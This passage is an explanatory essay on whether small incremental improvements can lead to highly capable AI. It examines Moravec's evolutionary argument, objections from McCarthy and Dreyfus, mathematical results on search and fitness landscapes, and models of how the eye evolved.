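# Can small improvements add up to highly capable AI, and how much does designer foresight speed them up?

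## The claim that small steps are enough, and the first objections to it

Incremental development means building something through a long series of small changes and testing each one. Changes that pass stay in the design, and the next change builds on them. Most large software grows like this, and every living species evolved like this without a designer. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1960s over whether a machine as capable as a person could be developed the same way. Some expect ordinary engineering gains to add up. Others think the gains will run out, or that the field needs a theory nobody has found yet.

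Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the optimistic view that small steps are enough. He argued that evolution reached human intelligence by small steps, and that engineers will make the same progress far faster. Unlike natural selection, engineers can look ahead, which raises the question of how much of the extra speed comes from foresight.

Here, an *increment* is one small change to a working design, which the builder tests before making the next. A *viable step* is an intermediate design that already works well enough to keep, such as an organism that survives, a product that sells, or a program change that passes its test. *Reach* is whether a search can arrive at a given design in a feasible time. *Pace* is how fast it arrives, and whether it improves smoothly or in jumps. A search can easily have reach without a fast pace, or the reverse. Evolution reached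 the human brain, but far too slowly for an engineering project, and a research programme can make quick gains for a decade in a direction that eventually allows no further progress.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, put the core of the argument into one paragraph of a paper that is mostly about mobile robots. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Natural intelligence evolved in small steps, and each step was an organism that could make a living.
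2. Engineers can follow a similar route with machines. Every technical step has a rough counterpart in evolution and is likely to benefit its makers and users.
3. The route demands "no great theories or insights", helpful as these may be.
4. Nature ran its experiments at a roughly steady rate while brains grew exponentially more complex. A steady engineering effort should therefore support exponential growth in robots too, especially as machines take over more of the design search.
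5. The history of vertebrate nervous systems serves as a guide, which makes the journey easier this time.
6. Therefore engineers can build artificial intelligence by small steps, in far less time than evolution took.

The premise about organisms is ordinary biology. The argument depends much more on whether engineers can follow a similar route, and Moravec's evidence for that is a series of robots that he matched to organisms by eye. Around 1950, the psychologist William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises", each with two vacuum-tube amplifiers, that danced around a lighted hutch and went in to recharge when their batteries ran low. Moravec ranked them with bacteria. The Stanford Cart of 1980 took five hours to cover 30 metres of obstacle course, a performance he called sluglike. By 2000, his own laboratory's robots were building dense three-dimensional maps of their surroundings, and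 he rated their computers as about equal to a guppy. The order is suggestive, but no test supports the pairings, and nearly all the abilities listed involve getting around. He expected the series to lead to general-purpose robots with lizard-level minds by perhaps 2010, but none had appeared by then.

Moravec was already confident that theory could wait when he wrote *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He complained that many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, finding the laws of intelligence before building the machines. He thought the problems were ones of scale and complexity, which would yield to "incremental improvements and occasional insights". He compared AI to aeroplanes, arguing that aerodynamics is best refined after some experience with bad aircraft.

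The same paper argues that small stages should work because they reduce the number of combinations a designer has to try. Finding the best assembly of parts for some function usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has twelve parts and ten candidates for each, trying every combination takes a trillion trials. If the designer instead makes four subassemblies of three parts, and settles each one before joining them, the count falls to four thousand, plus the work of fitting the four together. Moravec conceded that the result will probably use more parts and run less efficiently than the best possible design. He did not mention that the designer must also be able to tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole device exists. If no subassembly can be judged until the whole device works, building in stages does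 not reduce the number of trials.

### Where "ten million times" comes from

To support the claim about speed, Moravec compared the growth in the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period with the growth in the number of bits of memory in common large computers since the Second World War. Three of his pairs are enough to recover the result.

| Size (neurons or bits) | Nervous systems | Computers |
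|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | earliest vertebrates, 470 million years ago | rotating magnetic memory, 1955 |
| a few million | amphibians, 370 million years ago | magnetic core memory, 1965 |
| about 20 billion | hominid apes, 30 million years ago | the best-equipped personal computers, 2000 |

Neuron and bit counts both grow about 200,000-fold from the top row to the bottom row. This took nervous systems 440 million years and computers 45 years, a ratio of 9.8 million. The number of neurons doubled about every 25 million years, and the number of bits about every two and a half years. The ratio varies around that 9.8 million figure over other stretches of the series. For example, nervous systems took some 100 million years to go from worms with a few hundred neurons to the first vertebrates, while computers took 15 years to go from a few hundred bits to 100,000, a ratio closer to seven million.

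Matching one neuron to one bit is arbitrary, as Moravec noted, but the choice doesn't affect the ratio. If one neuron equalled a thousand bits, every figure for nervous systems would be a thousand times larger, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Capacity is what grew ten million times faster, and Moravec (1998) used that word in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, writing of "information handling capacity". His own robots show that competence lagged behind. The mainframe behind the Stanford Cart had 500 kilobytes of memory, or about four million bits. By his pairing of bits with neurons, that matches a salamander, but the Cart drove like a slug. The computer that ran the mapping program of 2000 had a thousand times as much memory, level with the early primates, but he rated the result a guppy. The pairing is arbitrary, so the exact animals don't mean much, but a count of bits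 plainly doesn't measure whether anyone has found a good use for them.

Computers got much faster between 1960 and 1990, but by Moravec's account, the machines available to individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second because budgets shrank as fast as prices did.

The ten-million ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of foresight, because it compares an industry that was trying to increase memory with evolution, which has no goal. Engineers' predictions helped computer memory grow, but so did money, factories and customers who wanted more of it. Nothing comparable pushed steadily for larger brains. Moravec himself wrote that new designs in both nature and technology are as likely to be simpler as more complex.

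Moravec also had to revise the distances in the guide "with directions and distances" that he saw in the vertebrate record. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first put the computing power of a human brain at about a trillion operations per second, then at ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, a hundredfold increase in about twenty years. Computing costs fell faster than he had expected, which largely made up for the last revision, but that was luck and doesn't show that the guide was accurate.

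### Designs that small steps may miss

In a page of notes titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser, objected to one inference in particular. Moravec had pointed out that all modern animals of more than a few cells have networks of neurons, and had taken this as a sign that such networks have overwhelming advantages. McCarthy called the argument fallacious, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He added that nature had only recently evolved a mechanism for making improvements by design, presumably meaning people. He allowed that he might have misunderstood Moravec, who might only be comparing nerves with hormones.

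Biologists have a picture for what McCarthy had in mind, called a *fitness landscape*. It lays out all possible designs as ground, with similar designs side by side, and the height at each point is how well that design performs. A search by small improvements only moves uphill, so it gets stuck at a *valley*, a stretch of worse designs between a good design and a better one. For example, someone who types with two fingers can get faster through small adjustments, such as shifting a hand or memorising a key, until no adjustment helps any more. Typing with all ten fingers would be faster still, but for the first few weeks it would be slower than what she does already. If she keeps only the changes that speed her up right away, she will never switch to ten fingers.

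McCarthy's remark supports the claim that engineers will be faster. Natural selection, like the typist who looks only at today's speed, may never have reached some better designs for a mind that engineers can reach. But the remark also weakens the claim that small viable steps are enough, because an engineer who accepts only such steps gives up part of the advantage McCarthy was pointing to.

Conversely, a step that was viable for an animal may not be viable for a product. Moravec himself reports that customers routinely turned away mobile robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. They wanted at least six months between missteps. Insects, he observed, take lethal risks all the time. A species with thousands of offspring can absorb losses that a warehouse with four robots cannot, so a chain of viable organisms does not guarantee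 a chain of robots that anyone will buy.

McCarthy also saw no guarantee that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He believed that the computers of the day could achieve it with good enough programs. Moravec later recalled him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec turned out to be right about neural networks, at least. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a paper critical of optimism about AI, Mitchell (2021) credits them with all the major advances of the preceding decade. McCarthy's logical point still holds, because the success of one design that evolved is no evidence about designs that never did. The success of neural networks also doesn't show whether researchers arrived at them by small steps or by a few major breakthroughs.

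### What foresight adds

*Foresight* means using predictions about untested designs to choose what to try next, or to accept a temporary loss. Moravec had already described the idea in 1976, when he wrote that human culture advances by trial and error "guided by the ability to predict the outcome of simple situations", together with a massive exchange of ideas. He believed this lets civilisation develop capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biology does. But the term covers several abilities with quite different roles.

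The most modest kind of foresight is knowing which small change will help. A teacher who points out the habit that slows the two-finger typist most saves her some experiments. Suppose a design allows a hundred small changes and only one of them helps. A *blind search*, whose variations arise without regard to whether they will help, needs about a hundred tries on average to find it. A designer who can predict the right change needs one. This foresight makes the search faster but doesn't lead to a better final design, because both searchers are improving the same design in small steps and will stop at the same point, where no small change helps.

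Accepting a temporary loss is different because it changes which designs can be reached. The typist signs up for a ten-finger course and puts up with some bad weeks because she has seen other people come out of it typing faster. Natural selection has no equivalent. An organism that does worse now tends to leave fewer descendants, whatever its line might have become later, so only luck can carry the line through to the later improvement. But a designer who accepts a loss takes a risk that blind search avoids, because if the prediction is wrong, the loss may not lead to a better design.

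A designer can also import a part made elsewhere. The typist can use a finger chart that somebody else has worked out. Moravec's robots always depended on imported parts. Their microprocessors came from a computer industry that made them for other purposes, and he planned to give the robots eyes from cheap digital camera chips. Biology has a more limited version of this. Sex mixes the genes of a species, and Moravec counted it among the ways evolution speeds itself up, but bats could not borrow feathers from birds. Importing raises pace because the designer skips the work of developing the part, and it can also extend reach when the part puts the design straight onto a higher hill. It takes foresight because the designer has to judge beforehand that the part will fit.

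These differences affect what an experiment can show. If an experiment only improves how well a search chooses which changes to try, it is evidence about how fast small steps make progress. It doesn't show whether they can cross a valley, where the intermediate designs perform worse than the starting one.

### The first-step fallacy

McCarthy's objection concerns designs that lie off the path of small improvements. An older objection is that the path may not lead all the way to highly capable AI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the phrase "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it well known. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the very start, so that even a trivial improvement in a program counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this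 to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon does get higher, but it can't learn from its progress how far climbing will take it, and in a taller tree it would only take longer to find out. Similarly, steady gains show that a search is moving uphill, but not how high the hill is, since small hills have slopes too. Researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, so early successes are a biased sample of the problems on the way to highly capable AI.

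Yet the charge of fallacy shows only that early success is weak evidence of further progress. It does not show that progress will stop, which is what Dreyfus wanted to conclude. Papert, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which attributed to him the thesis that the limit lay not far beyond what programs had already achieved. Papert answered that the failure of one algorithm does not make a problem unsolvable, and asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small early machines had failed. He added that a limit that exists "somewhere" has no bearing on research until someone says where it is. He also reported, with some pleasure, that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

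Papert's view of chess held up better than Dreyfus's. According to Moravec, programs rose from the bottom of the human scale in 1956 to the level of the world champion in 1997, with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. Chess is less useful for settling Dreyfus's point about general intelligence, because even a superb chess program may not lead any further toward it. Mitchell made the same complaint about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that admirers called a step toward general intelligence. Its successors have gone much further, but nobody could have known that they would from GPT-3's successes alone.

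To answer the charge, an optimist needs a reason to think the next steps exist that doesn't rest on the steps already taken. Moravec's appeal to evolution is an attempt to provide one, and it is stronger than the monkey analogy suggests. Unlike better tree-climbing, which has never led to the moon, a series of increasingly elaborate nervous systems did lead from worms to people, and this is true regardless of progress in AI. But it only establishes a path for organisms, which are made of living cells and pass their tests by surviving. To apply the argument to machines, one must also show that today's machines are on that path or on another that goes as far, and Moravec's only evidence for this was his comparisons by eye.

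Other independent reasons are possible. A proof might show that, for some class of problems, a route of small improvements always leads upward. A survey of many technologies might show how often such routes continue once they have started. The most direct answer would be a pattern that people wrote down in advance and that later steps then followed. The fallacy is to extrapolate from past success alone, and a forecast that could have failed but held up adds further evidence.

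## What mathematics says about small steps and about looking ahead

Mathematicians can calculate how many trials a search will need, given a set of possible designs, a score for each one and a rule for moving between them. The problems they can treat this way are far simpler than building a mind, but they separate two effects that Moravec's ten-million ratio combines: how much a search gains from useful intermediate designs, and how much it gains from predicting which change to make.

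### Two watchmakers and a safe

The economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the case for building in stages fourteen years before Moravec did. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

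Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the telephone rings while Tempus or Hora is adding a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. On average, completing an uninterrupted run of n parts takes (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 attempts to add a part, or about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora needs 10.6 for each ten-part unit and about 1,170 for the 111 units in a watch, so he finishes a watch almost 2,000 times faster.

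Simon's own quicker calculation gave a ratio of about 4,000. He counted five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, which is the work lost when an attempt is interrupted, although nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. The exact ratio matters little because it depends so heavily on how often the telephone rings. If it rings only once per 1,000 parts added, Tempus needs about 1,720 part-additions and Hora about 1,120, so the stable units help much less.

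The argument doesn't need a watchmaker. Simon pointed out that if parts come together at random and some combinations are stable, those combinations last long enough to become parts of something larger. He didn't take the numbers seriously as biology, but he used the argument to explain why nature is full of systems built from smaller systems. Among complex forms, these are the ones that had time to evolve. A useful design without stable intermediates would probably never have appeared in nature, so finding them behind everything that evolved can't show that every useful design has them. This supports McCarthy's objection to Moravec.

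Simon's other example, which is closer to engineering, is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. The clicks let him recognise a correct part before the whole combination is right, a condition Moravec left out of his argument about subassemblies.

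### A hundred switches

A slightly different lock shows what foresight adds. It has 100 two-way switches and opens only when all of them are right. Fifty start out wrong, but the searcher doesn't know how many or which. The number of trials he needs depends on what he can find out.

| What the searcher can find out | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| whether the whole device works | about 10³⁰ |
| whether the last flip was an improvement | about 450 |
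| one wrong switch before each flip | 50 |
| all the wrong switches at once | 1 |

If partial successes don't count, he has to work through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. At a billion trials a second, trying even half of them would take about 20 trillion years.

If each correct switch raises a score, someone setting 100 switches can flip one at random and keep the change when the score goes up. Half the switches are wrong at first, so an improvement takes about two tries. When only one wrong switch remains, finding it takes 100 tries on average. The expected total is 100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1, or about 450 tries. Working along the row instead of picking at random takes at most 100 tries, and it requires remembering which switches have been tried but no foresight.

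An adviser who names a wrongly set switch before each flip reduces the count to 50. If one measurement shows all the wrongly set switches, the searcher can flip them in a single step.

So the viable steps cut the work by a factor of more than 10²⁷, and foresight cuts what remains by a factor of 450. Both factors depend on the number of switches. With a million switches, half of them wrong, random flipping takes about 14 million tries, while a searcher with a complete report can still finish in one step. The advantage of foresight therefore grows a little faster than the number of switches, while the advantage of viable steps grows exponentially, because every extra switch doubles the number of combinations.

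Foresight can also replace partial credit. Someone with a correct list of the wrong switches can repair the device even if it doesn't work at all until all 100 are right. But the list can't come from testing the device if each test shows only whether it works. Simon named two sources of what he called selectivity in problem solving: the results of paths already tried, and experience with similar problems. In this case only experience with a similar device would help.

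### Flat ground

The scored switches were easy to solve in small steps because every correct setting earned something from the beginning. Often, though, a partly correct design earns nothing. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function, and how that time grows with the length of the sequence. If the time is *polynomial*, it grows like a fixed power of the length, such as its square. If it is *exponential*, every extra letter multiplies it, and long sequences soon take too long to find.

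In their model, a population searches for a target sequence in the four letters of DNA. A sequence succeeds if it differs from an ideal sequence in no more than a certain share of its positions. The successful sequences form a broad peak, and the landscape outside it is flat, so the population drifts there, one mutation at a time. The expected search time is exponential unless the peak includes sequences that differ from the ideal in three quarters of their positions, which is how much two random sequences differ on average.

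Drift is so unhelpful because, in a sequence that is right in half its positions, a random mutation is three times as likely to lead away from the ideal as towards it. Half of all mutations hit a correct letter and spoil it. The other half hit a wrong letter, but only one of the three possible replacements is right. The target is also small. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, about the length of a bacterial gene, even a peak that contains every sequence at least half right covers only about one sequence in 10⁶⁴.

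The expected time is still exponential when a population starts only a few mutations outside the peak, because drift usually leads it away. Having many independent populations search in parallel doesn't solve the problem either if they start far from the peak. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, sexual recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length, which is negligible compared with an exponential.

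A process that keeps producing good starting points does help. A cell sometimes duplicates a gene by accident, and the spare copy may be only a few mutations from a useful new function. Suppose the copy is 1,000 letters long and two mutations from the target. Of the 3,000 possible single-letter changes, two are right at first and one is right after that, so a drifting copy goes straight to the target about once in 4.5 million attempts. Most copies drift away and never return. But if the cell line keeps making new copies, one will reach the target, and doubling the length of the gene only quadruples the number of attempts needed. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that such a regeneration process takes polynomial time even when selection doesn't guide the intermediate steps.

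The exponential result assumes that only reaching the peak brings any reward. Evolution has produced long functional sequences, so it can't usually find them by drifting across flat ground from a random start. Engineers who save their work get much the same benefit as the gene-copying cell. A programmer who wants a new feature can start from a working program that already does something similar and return to it after each failed attempt. The programmer needs foresight to choose a program close enough to the goal, but not to return to it.

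### Uphill paths that are too long

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a general definition of what evolution can find. In his theory of *evolvability*, an organism has a rule for responding to conditions, and selection acts on the rule's average performance across many conditions. A class of rules is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to the best rule in a polynomial number of generations, using a population of polynomial size. Kaznatcheev (2013) explains in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that evolution, defined this way, is equivalent to a restricted kind of machine learning in which the learner receives only overall statistics, not individual cases.

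That restriction rules out some simple targets. Imagine an organism that senses 100 signals, each randomly on or off, and should respond whenever an odd number of the signals in a particular group are on. If it attends to any wrong group, even one that is off by a single signal, its response is right in exactly half of all cases. All the wrong rules score the same, so selection has no basis for favoring one over another. But an engineer who can inspect individual cases, rather than only the overall score, can treat each case as an equation about which signals belong to the group. Slightly more than 100 cases are usually enough to identify the group, provided the records contain no errors.

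Even when small improvements are available at every step until a peak, reaching that peak may take too long. If a design consists of n switches, and the correct setting of each doesn't depend on the others, an uphill search takes at most n successful steps. The search can take far longer when the switches interact. Kaznatcheev studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on a few other genes. He proved that even when each contribution depends on only two others, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among improvements can make the search short.

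He also described landscapes with only one peak, where an uphill path of fewer than n steps leads to the peak from every position. A population that takes random uphill steps can still take time that grows faster than any fixed power of n to reach the peak, even though someone who knew the whole landscape could take the short path.

Many such landscapes are based on a 1970s trick by the mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty. They built a many-dimensional cube on which a climbing rule visits every corner before it reaches the only peak. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes how each added variable doubles the length of the path. With 30 variables, the path visits more than a billion corners.

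These results cover the worst case on landscapes that stay fixed while the population climbs. They don't show how often such landscapes occur in nature or engineering. When Kaznatcheev wrote in 2013, the largest complete landscape that biologists had measured involved six genetic positions, far too few to tell. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, still called how common such landscapes are an open empirical question. The possible length of a climb depends heavily on how the parts interact. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, note that if the interactions among n switches form a tree, with no loops, no uphill path takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 steps for 100 switches.

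Their own construction links groups of eight switches in a chain, with only a few connections between neighbouring groups. Even in this simple structure, every uphill path from one starting position is exponentially long. Yet a method that uses the structure of the chain can find the best setting quickly. It works out the best arrangement of one group for each possible state of the switches that connect it to the next, stores the answers in a short table, and moves along the chain. A designer who knows how the parts fit together can use this method, but a search that only keeps improvements can't, so here the designer's knowledge affects what can be reached as well as how fast.

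There are also limits to what designers can do with knowledge of a landscape's structure. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) states that if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no polynomial-time method can find even a local peak on every landscape, whether or not it moves in small steps. So some landscapes are too hard for designers as well as for evolution.

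### Knowing the slope

When a design's score changes smoothly as the design changes, foresight mainly affects how fast the design improves. Suppose a design has n dials that turn continuously instead of n switches. The *gradient* is a list of n slopes, one for each dial, that show how much a slight turn changes the score. A designer who knows the gradient can turn every dial at once, each in proportion to its slope. This is *informed search*, which chooses its variations using some knowledge of what is likely to help. Here, that knowledge covers only small changes.

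Without the gradient, a search can pick a random direction, compare the scores at two nearby points along it, and move according to the difference. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved that such methods usually need at most n times as many steps as gradient methods, where n is the number of parameters being adjusted. With two parameters, a random direction often points roughly uphill or downhill, but with a million, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the steepest one, so moving along it barely changes the score. If the gradient method takes 1,000 steps on a problem with a million parameters, the random method may take a billion.

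A cleverer method can't remove the penalty in general. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) proves that on noisy problems, in the worst case, any method that uses only pairs of scores needs on the order of n times as many observations as one that uses gradients. If the method gets only one score at a time, the factor rises to n squared. Pairs are better because both scores come from the same random conditions, so much of the noise cancels. An engineer gets the same benefit by testing the old and new versions of a program on the same data.

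Gradients also take surprisingly little computation. When a formula consists of explicit differentiable operations, a program can compute all n slopes with at most four times the computation needed for the score alone, as Nesterov (2011) points out in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, an earlier version of the same work. Neural networks consist of such operations, so their developers can get a billion slopes with about as much computation as a few trials. They can do this only because they have access to the network's inner workings. The method doesn't work for old software that returns only a score, or for an organism.

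The penalty is in the number of trials, and many trials can run at the same time. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) reports bounds for one class of problems in which the total number of trials grows in proportion to n, but the number of rounds that must follow one another grows only as the fourth root of n. For a million dials, the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 32 instead of a million. A gradient-free search with enough parallel trials can therefore be quick, though it still needs many trials in total. This works because all the trials help to estimate the slope at one shared position, whereas the independent populations in Chatterjee's model have no slope to estimate.

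The comparison between the methods also assumes that the problem is *convex*, meaning shaped like a single bowl. On a landscape with many valleys, the gradient speeds up the descent but doesn't show whether a deeper valley lies elsewhere.

### How an improvement spreads

A population has another source of delay. A helpful mutation starts in one individual and can spread only through that individual's descendants. Suppose it gives its carriers a 3% reproductive advantage in a population of 100,000. Most such mutations disappear within a few generations by chance, while they are still rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in the 1920s that the chance of survival is roughly twice the advantage, or 6% here. The mutation therefore has to arise about 17 times, on average, before one copy takes hold. A larger population doesn't reduce the 6% chance.

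Once it does, the ratio of carriers to others grows by about 3% per generation. The ratio starts at 1 to 100,000 and has to reach about 100,000 to 1, which takes 2 × ln(100,000)/0.03, or about 770 generations. That is 16 days for bacteria that divide every half hour, and about 19,000 years for people, at 25 years per generation.

A designer copies the change into the next release, so every new unit has it without the 770 generations of spreading. She can also combine it with an improvement that a different team found the same week. But first she has to know that the change is an improvement. If a robot completes a task 50% of the time and the change raises this to 51.5%, she needs about 17,000 trials of each version to detect the difference reliably.

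Most of the time a population takes to improve passes before a helpful mutation takes hold. Suppose only one letter change would help, and copying errors produce it once in 100 million births. In a population of 100,000, it arises about once in 1,000 generations, but it usually dies out, so it takes some 17,000 generations on average to take hold. Spreading then takes 770 generations, so the population stands still for more than 95% of the time. In *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021) found that large populations with rare mutations normally evolve this way, with long standstills and quick replacements. Jumps in the record of a blind search therefore don't show that the changes were large.

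### Crossing a valley

Suppose an improvement takes two mutations, and the first one alone reduces its carriers' reproduction by 1%. In a population of 100,000, the chance that this harmful mutation takes over by luck is a decimal point followed by more than 800 zeros. In a population of 100, it is about 0.3%, compared with 1% for a mutation that has no effect. Small populations can therefore get past a harmful first step that would almost never take over a large one, although they also produce fewer mutations.

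A large population can still get across if one of the few carriers of the first mutation acquires the second before the carriers die out. With a 1% disadvantage, a line of carriers totals about 100 individuals before it ends. At one error in 100 million births, the chance that one of them acquires the second mutation is about one in a million. A new line begins only every 1,000 generations, and 6% of the double mutants survive. The crossing therefore takes about 17 billion generations, a million times as long as the wait for a single helpful mutation.

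A planner who knows about the better design makes two changes. She may not have to release the intermediate version, which is worse, because it can remain a prototype. This gives designers an advantage that no organism has, because they can work through versions that would not be viable in the market.

Without a prediction, she could also jump over the valley by making several changes at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Among 100 switches there are 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. A prediction leaves only a few of these to test.

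Small improvements can lead around some valleys. Kaznatcheev gives an example with three genes, where changing only the first two would require a loss along the way. Evolution can change the third gene first, then the other two, and finally change the third back, with a gain at every step. Having more ways to vary a design gives more chances for such a detour, although no theorem guarantees one.

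Bendixsen, Collet and colleagues (2019), in *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation*, measured a fitness landscape between two RNA molecules, one that cuts itself and one that joins strands together. They made all 16,384 combinations of the 14 changes that separate the two. More than half the combinations could do both jobs to some degree, usually badly. The researchers then simulated populations of 1,000 molecules on this landscape, and many stalled at low fitness for long periods. How fast a population adapted depended on where it started, but not on how many mutations separated the start from the summit. A period without selection for the new function let populations spread out across the landscape, which sped up their later progress. The team chose this region because the two functions lie close together there, so the amount of overlap may not be typical.

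A higher mutation rate might also help populations get past such obstacles, but selection doesn't favour it for that reason. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* found that mutation rates on rugged landscapes evolve to levels too low for the best long-term adaptation. Harmful mutations reduce their carriers' fitness immediately, while the benefit of crossing a valley may come many generations later.

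### When the prediction is wrong

While a planner is crossing a valley, she can't tell from the score whether she is right. If the better design she predicted doesn't exist, ten changes that each lower the score by 1% leave it almost 10% lower. She can limit the damage by keeping the old version and by first testing her prediction with a small experiment. AI developers test predictions this way using scaling laws, formulas that predict the results of larger training runs from those of small ones.

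Even without a valley, a wrong prediction can permanently limit how far a designer gets if it leads her to rule out changes she needs. Suppose a theory implies that 20 of the 100 switches don't matter, so she never touches them. If even one of the 20 is in the wrong position, she will never finish, while someone flipping switches at random and watching the score would finish in about 450 tries. If she only leaves the 20 until last, the bad theory slows her down very little, since testing every switch once takes at most 100 tries.

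Small viable steps make errors in foresight much easier to correct, so an almost correct theory is valuable to a designer who can test its parts separately and nearly useless otherwise. Suppose an adviser's list of settings contains ten mistakes, and the designer applies the whole list at once. If each correct switch raises the score, flipping switches at random fixes all ten in about 290 tries. If the score rises only when every switch is correct, she has to find the right set of ten among 17 trillion possibilities, even if she knows that there are exactly ten mistakes.

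A search with accurate predictions can also be slow if it looks only one step ahead. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a way to build single-peaked landscapes with 2n switches on which a search that always makes the best single change takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps to reach the peak. With 100 switches, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. Each added pair of switches makes the search complete its earlier climb, flip the new pair, and then climb again, which returns the old switches to their starting positions. The peak differs from the starting position in only two switches, and flipping them in the right order raises the score both times. A search that compared all 4,950 pairs at the start would reach the peak in one move.

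## What the evolution of eyes and brains shows, and what it cannot show

Moravec's main evidence was the natural record, and biologists understand some parts of it much better than others. The eye is one of the clearest cases, because biologists can use optics to calculate how sharp an image an eye of a given shape would form, even for intermediate shapes that left no fossils.

### From a flat patch to a lens

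Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, estimated how long natural selection would need to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye with a lens. The patch has a protective layer on top, light-sensitive cells in the middle and dark pigment at the bottom, and it registers light and dark but forms no image. In the model, the patch first sinks into a cup whose rim shades some cells, so light from different directions falls on different parts. The opening then narrows, as in a pinhole camera, which sharpens the image but dims it. Finally, protein becomes denser in the clear material near the opening until that material works as a lens.

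Nilsson and Pelger divided this route into 1,829 changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density. A line a tenth of a millimetre long that grew by 1% that many times would end up eight kilometres long. To convert steps into generations, they assumed that individuals differ by about 1% in a trait, that they inherit half of the difference, and that selection is weak. The population average then moves by only 0.005% per generation, so a 1% change takes 199 generations and the whole route takes about 364,000. That is a few hundred thousand years for a small animal that breeds once a year. Even if selection were ten times weaker, the eye would need less than 1% of the time since the Cambrian.

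*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. No virtual animals mutate or breed in it. Nilsson and Pelger knew what a good eye looks like, chose a route to it, and checked that the image improves all the way. They showed that a route of steady improvement exists and that selection could follow it quickly, but not that a blind search would choose it. Insect evolution took a different route and produced compound eyes, which form much coarser images than a lens eye of the same size could.

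The calculation also starts with cells that already respond to light, and it leaves out the nerves and brain an animal needs to use the image. It assumes that selection favours sharper vision in every generation. But eyes use energy, and some cave fish that gained nothing from theirs have lost them. The word "pessimistic" in the title refers only to the slow rate of change.

Nobody can make the same calculation for intelligence. Researchers can use optics to calculate how well any possible eye would see, but they have no formula for how much a small change to a brain would help, so they cannot check each step from worm to human. The case that small steps can produce intelligence has to rest on the fact that evolution produced intelligent animals at all.

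### What observers can learn from their own planet

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that since evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separate two versions of this argument. The first is only that the problem can't be extremely hard, since a blind process solved it. The second is that people could solve it by running evolution again on fast computers.

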